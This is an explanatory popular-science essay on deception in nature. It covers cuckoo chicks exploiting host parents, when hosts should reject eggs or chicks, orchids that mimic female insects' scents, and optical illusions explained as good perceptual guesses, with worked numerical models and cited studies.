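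The difference was due to the chicks' calls. One reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood about 3.6 times and a single cuckoo chick about 5.6 times, while a blackbird or thrush chick calls only about once a second. When the researchers played cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker beside a blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. Playing the calls of a warbler brood had the same effect.

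A cuckoo chick calls even faster than a whole brood of reed warblers because the parents also respond to what they see. They adjust their feeding to both the total area of the open mouths, or gapes, in the nest and the rate of calling, which together are a better guide to the chicks' need than either signal alone. The cuckoo's single gape is large and red, but its area is smaller than that of a brood's gapes combined. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the parents give the two signals equal weight and add them, and four warbler chicks score 4 for gapes and 4 for calls. A cuckoo whose gape scores 2 has to score 6 for calls to reach the same total of 8. Using two cues therefore doesn't protect the warblers, because the cuckoo can compensate for its smaller gape area by calling faster.

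Even honest begging may give parents little information about a chick's hunger. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, 2026) found that in spotless starlings, posture and calls together removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food. If that holds for other species, parents have little accurate information to check a false signal against.

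When experimenters add chicks to a host's brood, the parents work harder than they do for a cuckoo, at least for a while. Davies suggests that a cuckoo gains nothing by driving its foster parents to a pace they cannot sustain, since it depends on them for weeks. Ordinary chicks have a different reason not to call like a whole brood. A warbler chick that did so would do all the extra calling itself but share the extra food with its siblings, whereas a cuckoo has no other chicks left in the nest to share with.

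Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, whose hosts in Japan include a small bird called the red-flanked bluetail, adds false mouths instead. Its chick has a patch of bare yellow skin at the bend of each wing, close in colour to its gape, and it raises and shakes the wing when a parent arrives with food. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda saw host parents try to put food on the patch (*Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, 2005). Tanaka and Ueda explain that a chick alone in the nest attracts too little food, and that the patches simulate extra chicks (*Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, 2005). They tested this by colouring the patches black, and the chicks then received less food. According to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, the patches don't look much like mouths, but the nest is fairly dark. In poor light, a patch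 of the right colour in roughly the right place is enough.

Biologists once thought that a cuckoo's vivid gape was a supernormal stimulus. The idea lost favour for lack of experimental support, but Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) point out in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* that the earlier experiments had not accounted for how birds see. Cuckoo eggs may also benefit a little from exaggeration. They tend to be larger and more finely speckled than host eggs, and both features made dummy eggs more appealing to gulls.

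### Cuckoo calls at swallow nests

If the cuckoo's call works on any parent bird, it should work on species that cuckoos seldom use as hosts. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested this on barn swallows in north-eastern China, where the usual host is the oriental reed warbler. Over three breeding seasons, they placed a loudspeaker within 30 cm of nests that held the swallows' own chicks. Each nest had an hour of silence and then, in random order, an hour of swallow chicks' calls and an hour of calls from cuckoos that warblers had reared. In the last season, they also played the calls of a cuckoo that swallows had reared.

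Males brought food less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls, although the researchers had expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding. Females also brought food less often during the calls of warbler-reared cuckoos, but showed no significant change during those of the swallow-reared cuckoo.

The comparison with silence is the weaker evidence, because the silent hour always came first and the swallows may have grown tired or wary of the speaker. The comparison between cuckoo and swallow calls is sounder because the recordings were played in random order, but the cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter, and all the calls of the swallow-reared cuckoo came from one chick, older than the others, recorded on a mobile phone. The swallows could also see their own brood, whereas a real cuckoo would have thrown that brood out, so the experiment tests the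 call by itself rather than the whole exploit. Swallows in China do occasionally rear cuckoo chicks until the chicks leave the nest.

Other tests show that begging calls can work across species, though not reliably. Tian and colleagues cite work in which common cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, a North American species with no history of common cuckoos. In another experiment, the calls of the shiny cowbird, a South American parasite, increased feeding by house wrens, which it parasitises, and by great tits, which it does not. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* describes an experiment in which barn swallows raised chicks of three species but, once the young had left the nest, kept feeding only the brown-headed cowbird, a parasite. A call that works on one host can also deter another.

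Some brood parasites adjust their mimicry within a single lifetime. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, is usually raised by superb fairy-wrens, and its newly hatched chicks call like fairy-wren chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved young cuckoos to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the cuckoos' calls came to closely resemble those of thornbill chicks over the following days. A chick can vary its call and get a reaction within minutes, so it can find an effective call much faster than selection over generations could. But Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos reared by scarlet robins fail to match the robins' calls, according to *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*. The robins may not discriminate against the wrong call, in which case the chick has no reason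 to change it.

### When rejecting an egg pays

Accepting a cuckoo egg is a disaster for the host, so it may seem odd that any host does it. But a host that rejects odd eggs will sometimes throw out its own, and when cuckoos are rare most odd eggs are its own. Let p be the parasitism rate, which here stands for the chance that a suspect egg is foreign before the host considers its appearance. L is how many times likelier an egg is to look like this if it is foreign than if it is the host's. Ca is the cost of accepting a parasite and Cr the cost of a mistaken rejection. A host does better to reject the egg when

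> p × L × Ca > (1 − p) × Cr

The left side weighs the harm of keeping a foreign egg by how likely that mistake is, and the right side does the same for losing a good egg. Suppose that accepting a parasite costs four young and a mistaken rejection costs one (both values are invented). The egg must then look at least this suspicious:

| Parasitism rate p | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 25 |
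| 5% | 4.75 |
| 10% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 1 |

When the parasitism rate is 20%, any sign that an egg is foreign justifies throwing it out, but when the rate is 1%, the host should still keep an egg whose appearance is ten times likelier if it is a cuckoo's than if it is the host's own. Close mimicry protects the parasite by lowering this likelihood ratio, L, and egg signatures help the host by raising it.

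Davies and colleagues made a similar calculation with field data on reed warblers. A warbler that accepts every egg gets the value of four eggs from an unparasitised nest and nothing from a parasitised one. A warbler that tries to remove a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time, and even when it picks the right one, it breaks half an egg of its own on average. It ends up with an average of 1.75 eggs if the nest is parasitised and 3.6 if it is not. Trying to reject therefore gains 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest and loses 0.4 in an unparasitised one. If the warbler has no evidence about its own nest (L = 1), trying to reject is better than accepting only if cuckoos parasitise more than 19% of nests. In Britain they parasitised about 6% on average, and at that rate L would have to exceed about 3.6 for rejection to be better.

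The warblers' behaviour roughly fits. They accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. When the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, which in effect raised p, the warblers rejected the model egg 56% of the time. At Wicken Fen near Cambridge, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% a decade later, and rejection of badly matched eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Rejection fell too fast for genetic change to explain it, so individual warblers were probably adjusting to the risk.

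These adjustments can keep an exploit going indefinitely. When many hosts reject, parasites become scarcer until accepting is the better policy again. Davies describes a mathematical model that settles at a mix of rejecting and accepting hosts. On this view, the hosts are doing as well as they can, and the parasite benefits from being rare.

The alternative explanation is that some hosts have not yet had time to evolve defences. Brown-headed cowbirds spread through North America over the past two centuries as people cleared forests, and so met many new hosts. Birds of grassland and scrub, which have lived with cowbirds for longer, reject their eggs more than forest birds do. Among these older hosts, the species that lose most to cowbirds also reject most, but the newer hosts don't show this pattern. Davies concludes that each explanation holds for some species. Some hosts also have bills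 too small to remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they can only accept it or abandon the nest. Great spotted cuckoos in Spain appear to destroy the broods of magpies that reject their eggs, so accepting the eggs may do magpies less harm than rejecting them.

### Why hosts rarely reject chicks

A warbler that would throw out a slightly odd egg will still feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. The biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that this is because of how hosts learn. A host learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch. If that clutch contains a cuckoo egg, the host will accept such eggs from then on, but it will still recognise its own because it saw them too. A common cuckoo chick, however, leaves no other chicks in the nest, so a host that learned what its young look like from a parasitised first brood would learn only the cuckoo and would reject its own chicks for the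 rest of its life.

A simple model shows why learning fails here. Suppose a host has N broods in its lifetime, an unparasitised brood is worth 1, and cuckoos parasitise a share p of broods. With probability p, the host learns to recognise the cuckoo chick as its own and loses all its later unparasitised broods. With probability 1 − p, it learns to recognise its own chicks, and whenever it later finds a cuckoo chick, it abandons the nest and gains g, the value of starting again.

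> expected loss from learning = p × (N − 1) × (1 − p)
>
> expected gain from learning = (1 − p) × (N − 1) × p × g

The two expressions differ only in g. A replacement nest late in the season is normally worth less than a full brood, so g is below 1 and the loss is larger, no matter how common cuckoos are. A host therefore does better to feed whatever chick is in its nest.

Lotem's argument applies only to parasites that grow up alone. If the host's young survive alongside the parasite, even a host that learned from a parasitised brood will recognise its own chicks, so learning can benefit the host and the parasite may need a disguise. Davies notes that parasites reared with host young resemble them more often than those that grow up alone. Young *Vidua* finches, which share the nest with their hosts' chicks, mimic those chicks' mouth patterns and colours.

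Hosts that are good at rejecting foreign eggs are also under weaker selection to inspect their chicks. If cuckoos parasitise 10% of nests and the hosts throw out three quarters of the foreign eggs, only 2.5% of nests will contain a cuckoo chick. With the values in the table above, the L needed to justify rejecting a chick rises from 2.25 to 9.75. In practice the required L is even higher, because the cuckoo chick has already killed the hosts' brood by then, so rejecting it saves less.

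Superb fairy-wrens in Australia do reject cuckoo chicks. *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) reports that fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests that held a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo and every nest that held a lone shining bronze-cuckoo, but never abandoned their own broods. According to the University of Cambridge, the female stops feeding the chick and starts a new nest. She can recognise a cuckoo partly because it is alone, whereas a fairy-wren brood usually has three or four chicks, and she is more likely to reject one whose begging call sounds wrong.

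A host can use a chick's being alone in the nest as a cue without having learned what its own chicks look like, so it avoids the trap in Lotem's argument. Females do get better at spotting cuckoos after raising young of their own. Two other conditions probably help make rejection worthwhile. Cuckoos easily evade the fairy-wrens' defences at the egg stage, so cuckoo chicks stay common. Breeding seasons of five months are also not unusual in Australia, which leaves time for another brood and brings g closer to 1.

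The cuckoos have evolved in response. Fairy-wrens reject Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo less often than the shining bronze-cuckoo, possibly because Horsfield's specialises on fairy-wrens and the shining bronze-cuckoo uses them only occasionally. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) presents evidence that the specialist's chicks came to resemble fairy-wren chicks because hosts rejected those that did not.

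### How many hosts have escaped

There is no good count of the species that have escaped a brood parasite, partly because one that escaped long ago is hard to distinguish from one that parasites never used. The closest substitute is Davies's tally of how suitable hosts responded when researchers put badly matched eggs in their nests.

| Share of badly matched eggs rejected | Cuckoo hosts | Cowbird hosts |
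|---|---|---|
| Up to a quarter | 15 species | 27 species |
| Between a quarter and three quarters | 17 species | 5 species |
| More than three quarters | 26 species | 19 species |
| Total | 58 species | 51 species |

Of the 109 species, 45 reject more than three quarters of crude forgeries. A parasite with a better egg can still fool these hosts, as African cuckoos occasionally fool drongos. The count also does not measure recognition directly, because a host may recognise a foreign egg without ejecting it, as the title of *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* indicates.

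A few species may have escaped parasitism completely, at least locally. Spottiswoode and Stevens studied a third species at their Zambian site that is very good at spotting foreign eggs, and cuckoo finches no longer parasitize it there. The red-backed shrike used to be one of the most common hosts of the common cuckoo, but over about 30 years cuckoo chicks became scarce in shrike nests in Central Europe and disappeared from some places. Krausová, Veselý and colleagues (2022), in *Red‐backed shrike (Lanius collurio) versus common cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, tested whether the shrikes' aggression could explain this decline. An adult cuckoo looks like a sparrowhawk, which may discourage small birds from attacking it near their nests, but the shrikes attacked cuckoos anyway.

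## Orchids that imitate female insects

About a third of orchid species offer nothing to the insects that pollinate them. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* (2024) estimates that there are 6,500 to 8,000 such species. Most attract insects by resembling flowers that provide food. Orchids in at least 22 genera instead imitate female insects, and males pollinate the flowers while trying to mate with them. Biologists call this *sexual deception*. Here V is the strength of a male's mating response, and W is his chance of fathering offspring, which is zero with a flower.

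The number of sexually deceptive species is less certain. Schiestl's review *On the success of a swindle* (2005) and Brunton Martin's *Sexually deceptive orchids elicit sperm wastage* (2020) both put it at about 400, which is probably too low. *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* attributes more than 250 species to the Mediterranean genus *Ophrys* alone, and *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* (Phillips, van Kints and colleagues, 2025) reports several hundred in Australia. However, botanists disagree about how finely to divide *Ophrys*, as the title of *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species* suggests. Outside the orchids, researchers have found sexual deception in one daisy and one iris.

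### From scent to pollen

The Australian orchid genus *Chiloglottis* relies on thynnine wasps for pollination. *The discovery of 2,5-dialkylcyclohexan-1,3-diones* (Franke, Ibarra and colleagues, 2009) reports that the wingless female wasp spends most of her adult life underground. When she is ready to mate, she climbs to a perch and releases a sex pheromone, a scent that attracts males of her species. Winged males usually arrive within seconds, and the first one carries her off. A male that stopped to inspect her would often lose her to a rival, so he has good reason to act on scent alone.

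A *Chiloglottis* flower gives off the same scent. Once a male is close, the flower's look and feel also affect his behavior. He lands, usually on the enlarged petal called the labellum, and may try to mate with it. As he moves, he touches the column, which holds the flower's reproductive organs, and packets of pollen called pollinia stick to his body. The pollen is useful only if a second flower of the same species also fools him into touching it.

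These orchids attract males mainly by scent. Vereecken (2011) describes male bees trying to mate with small plastic beads that carried synthetic copies of the scent, and earlier experiments in which males approached flowers hidden behind mesh or velvet. But scent alone cannot put pollen in the right place. *Does morphology matter?* (2016) found that flower shape contributes both to the mechanical fit with the insect and to the resemblance to a female. In some tongue orchids (genus *Cryptostylis*), the male wasp has to back into the flower until the tip of his abdomen touches the column. The mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, has a shiny blue patch like the female wasp's wings and a fringe of reddish hairs like those on her body, according to *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*.

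An orchid can attract pollinators with an incomplete imitation of a female insect. *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* describes an Australian orchid, *Caladenia robinsonii*, that releases its sexual scent from the tips of its sepals. Of the wasps that landed, 57% tried to mate with those tips, but the 27% that tried to feed at the base of the labellum were the ones that moved pollen. A scent that attracts the right insect can therefore benefit the plant before its flower has evolved a convincing imitation of the female's body.

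### Identifying the active chemicals

A flower releases many compounds, and most have no effect on the pollinator. Chemists identify the active ones by separating the scent into its components and passing each over a male's antenna while recording the antenna's electrical activity. They then make the compounds that the antenna responds to in the laboratory, put them on dummies and count the males' responses in the field.

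In 1999, Schiestl and colleagues found that the early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, affects males of the solitary bee that pollinates it with the same compounds found in the female's sex pheromone. These compounds are common hydrocarbons from the waxy layer that keeps a plant from drying out. *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)* (Schiestl, Ayasse and Paulus, 2000) tested synthetic versions. Alkenes, which are hydrocarbons with a double bond, drew more approaches and pounces, while alkanes, which have no double bond, did no better alone than odourless dummies. The two together worked best, though the relative amounts also have to be right.

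*Chiloglottis trapeziformis* uses a simpler signal. Schiestl, Peakall and colleagues found that it attracts its wasp with a single compound, chiloglottone, which the female wasp also produces (*The Chemistry of Sexual Deception in an Orchid-Wasp Pollination System*, 2003). Franke and colleagues later identified two close relatives of the compound in other *Chiloglottis* species, and synthetic samples attracted the wasps that pollinate those species. Most of the species they discuss appear to rely on one compound, but one uses a blend of two in a ratio of about 1 to 5. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed that female wasps produce the two newer compounds, partly because the females are hard to find.

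Researchers have taken longer to understand the tongue orchids. All five Australian species depend on the same wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, for pollination. Phillips and colleagues put synthetic scents on red 3D-printed flowers and displayed them for three minutes at a time. They tested an acid found in the flowers, two waxy alkenes, and three aldehydes that should form when air breaks the alkenes down.

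| Scent on the printed flower (12 trials each) | Males that only approached | Males that landed | Landed males that tried to mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Alkenes | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Aldehydes | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Acid and aldehydes | 19 | 27 | 8 |

The tests took place on different days, and the wasps' activity varied, so comparisons between rows are rough, but the increase in landings is large. The acid seems to attract males from a distance, while the aldehydes seem to prompt them to land and try to mate. About 30% of landing males tried to mate with the printed flower, close to the 33% that an earlier study recorded at real flowers.

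Acid and alkenes together also produced some mating attempts, but only at about a thousand times the dose of the aldehydes. Phillips and colleagues therefore suggest that the orchid makes the alkenes, which air then turns into the active scent. They found only small amounts of the aldehydes in the flowers, and have not ruled out that the plant makes them directly.

Unlike the effects of the features of a gull's bill, which were roughly additive, these effects do not add up. Anyone who tested the acid and the aldehydes separately and counted only landings would probably have discarded both. When the acid is tested alone, its effect on approaches is the only sign that it belongs in the mixture.

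### How small the search can be

A signal made of one compound may have few possible variants. Franke and colleagues think that chiloglottones form when two fatty-acid fragments join, and cells produce such fragments all the time. The three chiloglottones they describe differ only in the lengths of two side chains. If each fragment could have 4, 6, 8 or 10 carbon atoms, there would be only 16 such compounds. By contrast, a signal with five ingredients, each at one of ten levels, would allow 100,000 blends. Selection could still improve such a blend one ingredient at a time if males respond partially to a partial match, as they did to the spider orchid's alkenes without the alkanes.

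Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of alkenes in the flowers of 18 of 20 species from *Ophrys* and related genera. They concluded that the ancestors of *Ophrys* already made alkenes before they deceived any bees. The evolution of mimicry then required changes in the amounts of these compounds.

Small genetic changes can make such adjustments. According to *Advances and prospects of orchid research and industrialization*, differences in *SAD*, a gene for an enzyme that inserts double bonds, account for differences in alkenes between *Ophrys* species. A single gene can also change the strength of a scent. *Orchid genome evolution and trait innovation* (2026) describes a regulatory gene from a moth orchid that increased the output of one family of scent compounds 950-fold in scentless orchids, though these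 compounds are not the ones that imitate female insects. *Genome of the early spider-orchid Ophrys sphegodes provides insights into sexual deception* (Russo, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2024) provides a genome that researchers can search for more of the genes involved.

Slight changes to a deceptive flower can also drastically reduce pollination or attract a different pollinator, according to *Genome Assemblies of the Daisy Gorteria diffusa Elucidate the Molecular-Genomic Basis* (2026). A different pollinator may benefit the plant. *Hybrid floral scent novelty drives pollinator shift in sexually deceptive orchids* tested hybrids of two *Ophrys* species on males of five bee species that neither parent relied on, and males of one of these species visited the hybrids frenetically.

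An orchid lineage could evolve to fool any insect species whose females' scent was easy for a plant to make and whose males visited the right places. The known cases are therefore weighted towards insects with easily copied signals, and we can't tell from them how long a plant would take to evolve a copy of the signal of an insect chosen in advance.

### When males prefer the flower

An imperfect copy of the female's scent can attract males more strongly than the real scent. In *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, Vereecken and Schiestl (2008) compared an *Ophrys* orchid with the females of its pollinator, a solitary bee that lives in the same area. The flower's scent resembled the females' but had a higher proportion of certain alkenes, and males responded more strongly to the flower. Science News likened the flower's scent to that of a female from out of town. A preference for unfamiliar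 females may help males avoid mating with relatives, since the bees rarely travel far.

The flower also gains more than the female does from attracting males more strongly. According to the study's lead author, males are so plentiful that nearly every female mates as soon as she emerges from the ground, whereas only about 10% of flowers get a visit. Selection therefore puts little pressure on female bees to produce the scent that males like best, so an imitator can evolve a more attractive one.

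The mirror orchid is a second example. In *Pollinator attraction in a sexually deceptive orchid by means of unconventional chemicals*, Ayasse, Schiestl and colleagues (2003) found that males were more attracted to the flowers than to their own females. Biologists had assumed that *Ophrys* flowers were less attractive than females and that males ignored them once females appeared.

*Chiloglottis trapeziformis* exaggerates features of the female wasp rather than presenting new ones. Its flowers are larger than the female and produce up to 100 times as much chiloglottone. Schiestl reports that males prefer both larger females and stronger doses, so the flower may be a natural supernormal stimulus. This is consistent with Ghirlanda and Enquist's review, which found that increasing a stimulus's intensity often strengthens a response more than rearranging its pattern does.

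Some orchid traits fall short of what males prefer. The wasp that pollinates *Chiloglottis trilabra* most often visits flowers held above the plants' average natural height. Something other than the wasp's preference must be keeping the plants shorter, perhaps the resources needed to grow and support a taller stem.

Tongue orchids draw the most extreme response from male insects. Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein (2008), in *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation*, found that males frequently ejaculate on the flowers and waste large amounts of sperm. This shows that a flower can trigger the complete mating sequence, but not that males prefer it to a female. Ejaculation on orchids is also rare, and Phillips and colleagues know of only one other confirmed case, a South African orchid that deceives a beetle.

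### Learning and low success

Charles Darwin found it "utterly incredible" that bees would keep visiting flower after flower for nectar that was never there. His doubt was partly justified, because insects learn to avoid deceptive flowers, including sexually deceptive ones. In an earlier study at one of the sites that Phillips and colleagues used, 33% of wasps that landed on a tongue orchid tried to mate with the first flower, falling to 22% at the second and 11% at the third. About three quarters of visitors left the patch straight after the first flower. Researchers who study these insects therefore have to keep moving their bait, and in the printed-flower tests each display was at least 10 metres from the last.

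Males that visit the early spider orchid learn the scent of individual flowers and then avoid it. *Evolution of reproductive strategies in the sexually deceptive orchid Ophrys sphegodes* (2000) points out that visits are rare, so a plant should benefit from anything that gets a male to try more than one of its flowers. Variation in scent between flowers could do this. After pollination, a flower releases more of a compound that female bees secrete and use to line their nests, and that repels males, according to Science News' *Phew! Orchid perfume turns revolting*. This presumably leaves males free to visit flowers that still need pollen.

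Because males learn from being deceived, deception should become less effective as it becomes more common. For example, if 20 males each collect pollen at one flower, deliver it to a second and then avoid the area, at most 20 flowers can set fruit. That is 20% of the flowers in a patch of 100, but only 2% in a patch of 1,000. A flower with an unusual scent or colour might do better than its neighbours, because fewer males have learned to avoid it.

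Evidence that rare types have an advantage is mixed, and much of it comes from orchids that imitate food. In an experiment that Schiestl reviews, bumblebees leaving an unrewarding flower of one colour tended to switch to the other, which favoured the rarer colour. A survey of wild populations of the same species found no such advantage, and neither did an experiment with painted flowers of another species. Males' learning makes the effect plausible in sexually deceptive orchids, but Schiestl describes only the potential for it. *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication* (2026) likewise states only that learning can limit how common and widespread deceptive flowers are.

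Deceptive orchids can persist even though most of their flowers never set fruit. In a ten-year survey of a lady's slipper orchid, which deceives insects looking for food, only 2% of flowers set fruit. Sexual deception generally succeeds even less often than food deception, according to *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species*. But many orchids live for years, and a single fruit can contain thousands of seeds, so a plant needs few fruits to reproduce.

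Deceiving males may even improve the orchids' seeds by reducing pollination within the same plant, which leads to inbreeding. When experimenters added nectar to a food-deceptive orchid, bees stayed longer and moved more pollen between flowers of the same plant. A deceived male tends to fly away. After trying to mate with one Australian orchid, wasps flew an average of 32 metres and up to 132 metres. In another species, 87% of pollinations were between different plants. The benefit isn't universal, since the male ants that pollinate a third Australian orchid make 88% of their flights within groups of genetically identical plants.

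### Why males have not evolved resistance

Learning protects a male only after a flower has fooled him. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, suggest that males haven't evolved to ignore the flowers from the start because a male that rejects more flowers also rejects more females. A host bird faces a similar trade-off when deciding whether to reject a doubtful egg.

In their model, females' signals vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the flowers' signals vary by the same amount around an average of x. A male accepts anything within a chosen distance of 0. Let p be the share of females he accepts, m the share of flowers he accepts and α the share of his encounters that are with flowers. If a real mating uses one unit of time and energy, mating with a flower uses r and a rejection uses s, his success is

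> (1 − α)p ÷ [(1 − α)p + αmr + s(1 − (1 − α)p − αm)]

The numerator counts a male's matings with females, and the denominator adds up all the effort he uses. Suppose that half his encounters are with flowers, that mating with a flower takes half as much effort as mating with a female, and that rejecting a signal takes a tenth as much. The table compares a choosy male, who accepts signals within 1.5 of the female average, with one who accepts every signal.

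| Flowers' average distance from females (x) | Females the choosy male rejects | Flowers he rejects | Choosy male's success | Success if he accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 93% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 13% | 31% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 13% | 13% | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Being choosy benefits a male greatly when the imitation is poor, hardly at all when it is good, and harms him when it is perfect. In the full model, males often become more discriminating at first and then, in Lehtonen and Whitehead's phrase, "give up" as the mimicry improves. If mimicry places little burden on the orchid, this happens even when being fooled does the male great harm. The proportion of mimics affects how choosy males become during this process but not its outcome. A scent made of one or a few compounds that take little energy to produce is especially vulnerable, because it offers few ways to tell a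 copy from the original.

The model leaves out learning during a male's lifetime and holds the females' signal fixed. If females evolved a new signal and males evolved to prefer it, they might escape the deception. The orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* can harm the female wasps whose scent it mimics. *How an orchid harms its pollinator* (Wong and Schiestl, 2002) found that males could not tell the orchid's scent from a female's. Males also learn to avoid orchid patches, so a wingless female calling from inside one may fail to attract a mate. Later experiments suggested that she can solve this by walking out of the patch, but nobody has shown that the behaviour evolved in response to orchids.

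Another proposal is based on haplodiploidy in wasps and bees, in which fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a female that never mates can still have sons. If orchids use up enough sperm or distract enough males to leave some females unmated, the next generation should contain more males, and therefore more pollinators. Brunton Martin, Gaskett and O'Hanlon (2021), in *Museum records indicate male bias in pollinators of sexually deceptive orchids*, found the predicted excess of males among the pollinators. A population model also suggests that haplodiploidy can make it easier for an orchid and its pollinator to coexist.

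The evidence is still indirect. Collectors may catch more males because males fly around looking for mates, and museum records cannot show that orchids cause an imbalance. Nearly all the deceived insects are haplodiploid, but this may only be because most are wasps and bees. Schiestl suggests that orchids exploit these groups because of other features of their behaviour. Haplodiploidy is also not essential, since some deceived pollinators are flies or beetles.

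Even if the proposal is right, it explains why the wasp population survives, not why males remain easy to fool. A haplodiploid male has no sons, so the extra males that unmated females produce carry none of his genes. He still wastes any sperm he leaves on a flower, so selection should favour males that can avoid the flower without missing females.

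## Optical illusions in human vision

A person who misjudges a drawing usually loses nothing, whereas a wasp that mates with an orchid may lose time and sperm. Psychologists created many of the best-known optical illusions to study vision, and they have measured the effects closely. Here V is the lightness, length or speed that a viewer perceives, and W is how well this perception matches the real value, which anyone can measure with an instrument.

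Many different scenes can send the same light to the eye, so the brain has to guess which one is there. A way of guessing that works well in ordinary scenes will fail in some unusual ones, and illusions are the result.

### A light square in a shadow

Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, published the checker-shadow illusion in 1995. It shows a board of light and dark squares with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. A light square in the shadow looks much paler than a dark square outside it, although both are the same grey on the page.

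The light that reaches the eye from a matte surface depends on the light falling on it and the share it reflects:

> luminance = illumination × reflectance

Suppose the light squares reflect 60% of the light and the dark ones 30%, and the shadow cuts the illumination from 100 units to 50. A light square in the shadow reflects 50 × 0.6 = 30 units to the eye, and a dark square in full light also reflects 100 × 0.3 = 30. To judge how light a square's paint is, a viewer has to separate the illumination from the reflectance, which is impossible without more information.

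The rest of the picture supplies that information. Adelson's laboratory, the Perceptual Science Group at MIT, lists several clues. The light square in the shadow has darker neighbours, which suggests that it is paler than average. The shadow has a soft edge while the squares have sharp ones, and people tend to discount gradual changes in light. Where four squares meet, their edges form an X, which usually indicates a change of paint rather than of lighting. A viewer who uses these clues to put the illumination at 50 in the shadow and 100 outside it will correctly conclude that the light square reflects 60% of the light and the dark square 30%.

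The laboratory therefore considers the effect a success of vision, whose job is to identify objects rather than measure light. *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, an interactive version, likewise notes that people asked which square is brighter sensibly judge the material, and are wrong only about the shade of the ink. But the same clues could mislead someone about a real floor. If a decorator painted a soft-edged grey patch across the tiles, people might take it for a shadow and think the painted tiles were paler than they are. Moving the lamps would expose the trick, because the patch would not move.

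Researchers disagree about how much inference the illusion requires. Some think early visual processing can produce it through simple comparisons between neighbouring parts of the image, without estimating the lighting.

### Two lines with fins

In 1889, the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described his illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. Each line has a pair of short fins at both ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it like arrowheads. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes an experiment by Suzuki and Arashida in which the line with arrowheads had to be about 28% longer than the other before people judged them equal.

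The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that people see the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion as corners in depth. Outward fins resemble the far corner of a room, and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. If two edges have the same length in the eye's image but one is 3 metres away and the other is 2 metres away, the farther edge must be one and a half times as long. In Gregory's account, the visual system therefore enlarges the line that appears farther away. According to another account, people partly average the line's length with that of the whole figure, which is longer when the fins spread outwards. Several mechanisms may contribute to the illusion.

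Whatever the mechanism, the Müller-Lyer bias matches a regularity in the world. Howe and Purves used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in photographs of grass, trees and gentle slopes, with few if any human-made objects. They looked for places where the image matched the Müller-Lyer figure and measured the real objects there. Lines with outward fins tended to come from physically longer objects. This tendency stayed about the same when they added scenes with buildings.

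### Why faint patterns seem slow

In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) turned the idea of a good guess into a mathematical model of how people see motion. In this Bayesian account, the perceived speed is the value of v that maximizes

> likelihood of the measurement given v × prior probability of v

The likelihood is how probable the eye's measurement would be if the object moved at speed v. The prior is how common that speed is in general. Weiss and colleagues assumed that measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. A model built on these two assumptions accounted for a wide variety of motion illusions.

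One of the effects it explains is that a low-contrast pattern seems to drift more slowly than a high-contrast pattern moving at the same speed. Let m be the measurement and σ the width of its noise, and let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero with width s. The product is then proportional to

> exp(−(m − v)²/2σ²) × exp(−v²/2s²)

and it is largest at

> v = m × s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

The noisier the measurement, the closer the guess moves to zero. The table uses invented values, with a prior of width 10. Its last two columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error across all speeds, weighted by how often each speed occurs.

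| Contrast of the pattern | Noise σ | Average perceived speed when the real speed is 10 | Typical error of the measurement alone | Typical error of the Bayesian guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 9.6 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| Low | 5 | 8.0 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Very low | 10 | 5.0 | 10.00 | 7.07 |

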